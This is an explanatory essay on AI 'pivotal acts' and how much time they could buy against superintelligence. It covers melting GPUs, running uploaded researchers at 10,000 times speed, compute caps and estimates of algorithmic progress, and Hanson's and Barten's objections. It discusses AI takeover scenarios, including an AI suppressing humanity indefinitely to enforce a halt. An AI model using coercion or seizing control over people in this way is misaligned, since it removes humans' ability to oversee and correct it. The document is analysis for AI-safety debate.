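Some people in the same discussion thought this quite likely. One pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, and that chip designers would try to invent a chip the machines didn't recognise. A defender of the example replied that anyone who could make the first move could also make the next ones. That is probably right, but the AI would have to keep outwitting people and stay safe for as long as the suspension lasted.

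Another participant expected the nearest government to arrest the team and seize its AGI as soon as the chips melted. Yudkowsky had no good answer, and couldn't see a realistic way for a leading laboratory to get into a position to carry out such an act even if somebody had solved the alignment problem. The closest he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. The other participant doubted that a small country could keep an AGI that every major power wanted. Yudkowsky counts this problem as part of the difficulty of a pivotal act, along with whatever else people must do to stop things from collapsing right afterwards.

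### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times the speed

An act can also buy time without stopping anyone. In one of Arbital's examples, a task AI builds a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. The AI can design nanotechnology, but its makers don't let it model human minds in great detail, so it has to design the scanner without simulating whole brains as tests. Its operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

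For every day that passes outside, each researcher has about 27 years to work. That comes to 10,000 years each per calendar year, or 500,000 researcher-years for the group. If a rival were six months behind and didn't slow down, each researcher would still have 5,000 years before it caught up.

The fifty uploaded researchers would still have to solve alignment, and according to Arbital they might fail. The upload counts as pivotal anyway because it greatly improves their chances. They could do decades or centuries of unhurried work and check it, whereas without the upload they would be racing the rest of the world at the same speed. Half a million people working for one year could put in the same number of hours, but they couldn't build on a result that takes ten years to reach.

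However, the researchers would think 10,000 times faster while ordinary computers ran no faster. To an uploaded person, each half-hour training run in Anthropic's tests of automated researchers would seem to take about seven months, and a one-week run would seem to take almost two centuries. Uploading would therefore help most with mathematics and philosophy. It would help much less if people can learn to align AIs only by experimenting on them.

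More time also does little to help researchers who are pursuing the wrong approach. Yudkowsky expects that ordinary researchers would still choose a wrong method after a hundred years, and uploaded researchers would get through those hundred years in less than four days. If he is right, who the fifty people are matters more than how long they have, and somebody may need to enhance them first.

### How long a cap on computing power would last

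Governments could buy time in a more ordinary way by capping computing power, as in the draft agreement from MIRI's researchers. But better algorithms would gradually make a fixed cap useless.

Suppose an ASI needs a thousand times more computing power than the cap allows. If better algorithms cut that requirement by the same factor each year, then

*years the cap lasts = log(1,000) / log(yearly factor).*

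For example, if an ASI needs a thousand times as much computing power as the cap allows, and the requirement falls tenfold each year, somebody can build one without exceeding the cap after three years. The thousand is an invented figure, because nobody knows how much computing power an ASI needs. The calculation also assumes that research on algorithms continues at its present pace.

Estimates of the yearly factor range from three to 60. The older figure of three, which Scher and colleagues used for the draft agreement, is based on models released up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates close to it, including Amodei's guess of about four. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might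 Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives either 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the same data.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | How long the cap lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate, models up to 2023 | 3 | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 3.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.7 years |

Ho and colleagues first gave each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much computing power alone raises the score, since Meta trained the models within each family by the same method but with different amounts of computing power. They credited the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. The estimates from the three families differed widely, and the yearly factor could be anything from 1 to 50. The cap would last forever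 at a factor of 1 but less than two years at 50.

Aaron Scher, who made the MIRI estimate, used a simpler method. For models of about the same ability, he measured how quickly the smallest amount of computing power used to train one had fallen. He often had only a few models to compare, and his results ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 across levels of ability. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic suspected that two wastefully trained models had produced the high numbers. Scher left them out and got 44 instead of 60, with the median still at 16. The critic withdrew that claim but still thought the method unreliable. They disagreed less than it had seemed, since Scher expected a factor of about 20 over the next year and the critic's own forecast implied about 13.

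The factor of 60 is probably too high for the first ASI. Scher measured catching up, which means reproducing at lower cost what somebody else has already done. Followers know that the goal is possible, and they can train a small model on a large model's answers. Developers of the first ASI would have neither advantage. Catching up is still the right thing to measure if a dangerous model already exists when the cap begins.

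A cap might also slow research. In experiments cited by Epoch AI, an older design called the LSTM needed about 6 times as much computing power as the transformer in a small training run, but 26 times as much in a run thirty times larger. If the best ideas work mainly at large scale, much of the measured progress happened because companies kept training larger models, which a cap would prevent. Researchers limited to small models also couldn't easily tell which ideas would work on large ones. However, much of the progress probably came from better training data, which people could keep improving under a cap.

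Other trends would shorten the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that AIs may take over research on algorithms relatively early, because it is mostly intellectual work. The same money also buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, so a secret project could afford more. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers to catch the same kind of AI.

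By the same formula, slowing the research is more effective than tightening the cap. Making the cap ten times stricter adds about two years if the yearly factor is 3, but only seven months if it is 60. If restrictions reduced the factor from 6 to 1.5, the same cap would last 17 years instead of 3.9. To get 17 years without slowing the research, governments would have to make the cap more than ten billion times stricter.

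### Time pressure among the winners

Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects* that a group might be in a hurry even if it had no rivals left. He starts with a very favorable scenario, in which a limited AI uploads a team of enhanced people, permanently removes the threat from all other projects, and keeps everyone on the team calm and sane. If a majority of the team votes to launch a Sovereign, the AI ensures that the Sovereign pursues exactly the goal they chose. A majority can also take away members' votes, in case an enhancement goes wrong.

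The team gives each new enhancement to only a quarter of its members. One day the members with the latest enhancement realise that it has changed their values. The others could find out at any time and take away their votes. The team had planned to spend a long time checking a popular proposal for the Sovereign's goal, but these members now have a reason to launch it quickly, while they can still influence the details. They are also the most capable people on the team, and probably the most persuasive.

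The danger is that the proposal has a flaw nobody has noticed. One fairly prominent version of CEV turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and the flaw went unnoticed for years. Cederborg also doubts that people who are good at making an AI pursue a goal are necessarily good at judging the goal. He compares the two skills to putting a man on the moon and predicting how that will affect society.

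The same pressure can arise among ordinary people. Suppose a whole population controls the limited AI, and launching a Sovereign takes a two-thirds majority. If 70% of people support one proposal, and that share falls by a percentage point a year, its supporters have a little over three years to launch it.

John Wentworth objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another reader pointed out that Arbital's definition requires only a large improvement in the chance of a good outcome, and Wentworth agreed. Cederborg has a different reason to doubt that launching such an AI would be pivotal. The launch would reduce the risk of extinction but raise the risk that somebody successfully gives a Sovereign a terrible goal. It might therefore do more harm than good, in which case it wouldn't be a pivotal act.

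The team could probably avoid this trap. It would lose nothing by waiting, so the limited AI's builders could make the AI refuse to launch any Sovereign for the first thousand years. But they would have to think of this rule and agree on it before they knew who would benefit from breaking it, and they might have only a few months to do that and finish the AI.

### Consent or control

Otto Barten objected in 2025 that people could replace the burned GPUs, and he thinks the real difficulty is preventing that. He expects people to rebel if nobody explains why they mustn't replace them, so the AI would have to suppress humanity forever. He thinks this suppression is the most important part of the act and that the act's advocates leave it out. An AI that can suppress everyone could prevent a rival ASI in many ways besides destroying chips.

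Barten probably exaggerates how many people the AI would have to suppress, since only a few companies can make AI chips. An enforcer could concentrate on those companies and on researchers with the necessary skills. This would become harder over time, because better algorithms would let more people build something dangerous with the computers they already had.

Barten proposes a pivotal act without any suppression. An aligned ASI would demonstrate how powerful it could become, without harming anyone and, as far as possible, without breaking any laws. It would explain that the next such AI might kill everybody, and that people could prevent this by regulating AI and hardware. Then it would switch itself off and leave the decision to them. Barten calls this a "gentle foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.

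If the demonstration persuaded people, governments could enforce a ban with much less coercion. But it might also shorten the time available, because everyone else, including governments, would learn from one project's success that an AI this powerful can be built. Barten's plan also needs a very well-aligned AI, which could take over the world but chooses to switch itself off. Developers who had such an AI would be giving up their best means of stopping the next powerful AI and relying on governments to stop it instead.

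### A halt that nobody lifts

The economist Robin Hanson worries that a halt could last too long. In *This time is always different*, he says we haven't seen a committee hold back a change until it seemed good and then allow it. Committees with that power have typically "just blocked change indefinitely". He also finds the powers needed for a global pause frighteningly large. He thinks people wouldn't learn much about AI during a pause, because most of what they know about it comes from experience.

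Hanson bases this on how people have treated big changes in general. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, had already described a broader fear that continued change might take civilisation somewhere people don't want to be. On his reading of history, regions that blocked big changes have done badly on average. When a reader asked for a change that people had blocked indefinitely, he named nuclear energy. Another reader replied that the United States alone still has 94 reactors, and Hanson answered that the potential was vastly larger. This is a fair point about how much was lost, but it weakens his claim, since people limited nuclear energy without stopping it.

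According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research were quickly lifted, while governments turned other moratoriums into indefinite bans. Hanson's rule therefore has exceptions, although the 1974 example may not be very reassuring, because the scientists who stopped that research wanted to do it and so had good reason to start again.

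Hanson has a related worry that people might never make enough progress to lift a moratorium. Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong commenter who wants to use task AIs to maintain a moratorium, sees nothing in current knowledge to justify this worry. He thinks theorists could learn from gradually improving task AIs. "We haven't been at it for even a million years yet," he wrote, and he thinks it would take a very long time before anyone could conclude that progress had run out.

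Nesov gives a good reason to expect that researchers would keep learning, especially if the halt still allowed them to use some AIs. But a committee might refuse to lift the halt even after the researchers had succeeded, because lifting it too early could kill everyone, while waiting another year would only postpone benefits that nobody had seen yet. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, officials should be that cautious for a long time. Hanson disagrees with him about the danger. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants and doesn't expect them to kill their ancestors, so he thinks a halt would sacrifice a lot to prevent a fairly unlikely disaster.

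A halt could also keep restricting AI development long after it had stopped preventing ASI. A cap on computing power might remain law for a century even though better algorithms had made it useless after five years. Law-abiding developers would still be giving up the benefits of AI, while anyone willing to break the other rules could build an ASI without exceeding the cap.

### What the time has to produce

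If people ever want to build an ASI, they have to use the time a pivotal act buys to achieve full alignment. Otherwise, they have to turn the temporary halt into a lasting ban.

Suppose full alignment takes another twenty years of research. Uploaded researchers could do that work in less than eighteen hours if they needed no slow experiments. With the same invented margin of a thousand, a cap on computing power would last twenty years only if the yearly factor were about 1.4 or less, far below all the estimates in the table. A twenty-year halt would therefore need either strict limits on research as well or a cap that governments kept lowering.

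The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, would instead set a date, delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence forever, but they want the world to be ready for it. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan, say that the economy would still roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Researchers would have far more capable AIs to study than under a strict halt, which partly answers Hanson's point about learning, but those AIs would also be more dangerous. If nobody had solved alignment by 2040, people would have to extend the delay or risk building superintelligence anyway.

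Solving alignment might not be enough, because somebody would still have to decide what to align the ASI with. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* lists other problems that would remain, including misuse, concentration of power, AI welfare and mistakes about morality. On this view, people can't leave these problems for an ASI to solve, so the halt has to last long enough to solve them too.

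A lasting ban doesn't require full alignment, but people would give up everything a good ASI could do for them. One participant in the discussion with Nesov counted this loss as an existential risk in itself. Every generation would also have to enforce the ban, including those that no longer remembered why anyone had wanted it.

Even a very good ban would probably fail eventually. A ban with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year would have about a 50% chance of failing within 700 years. Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act by its effects a billion years later. Over that span, unless each generation enforces the ban better than the last, the ban too only buys time, and somebody has to use that time to solve alignment.
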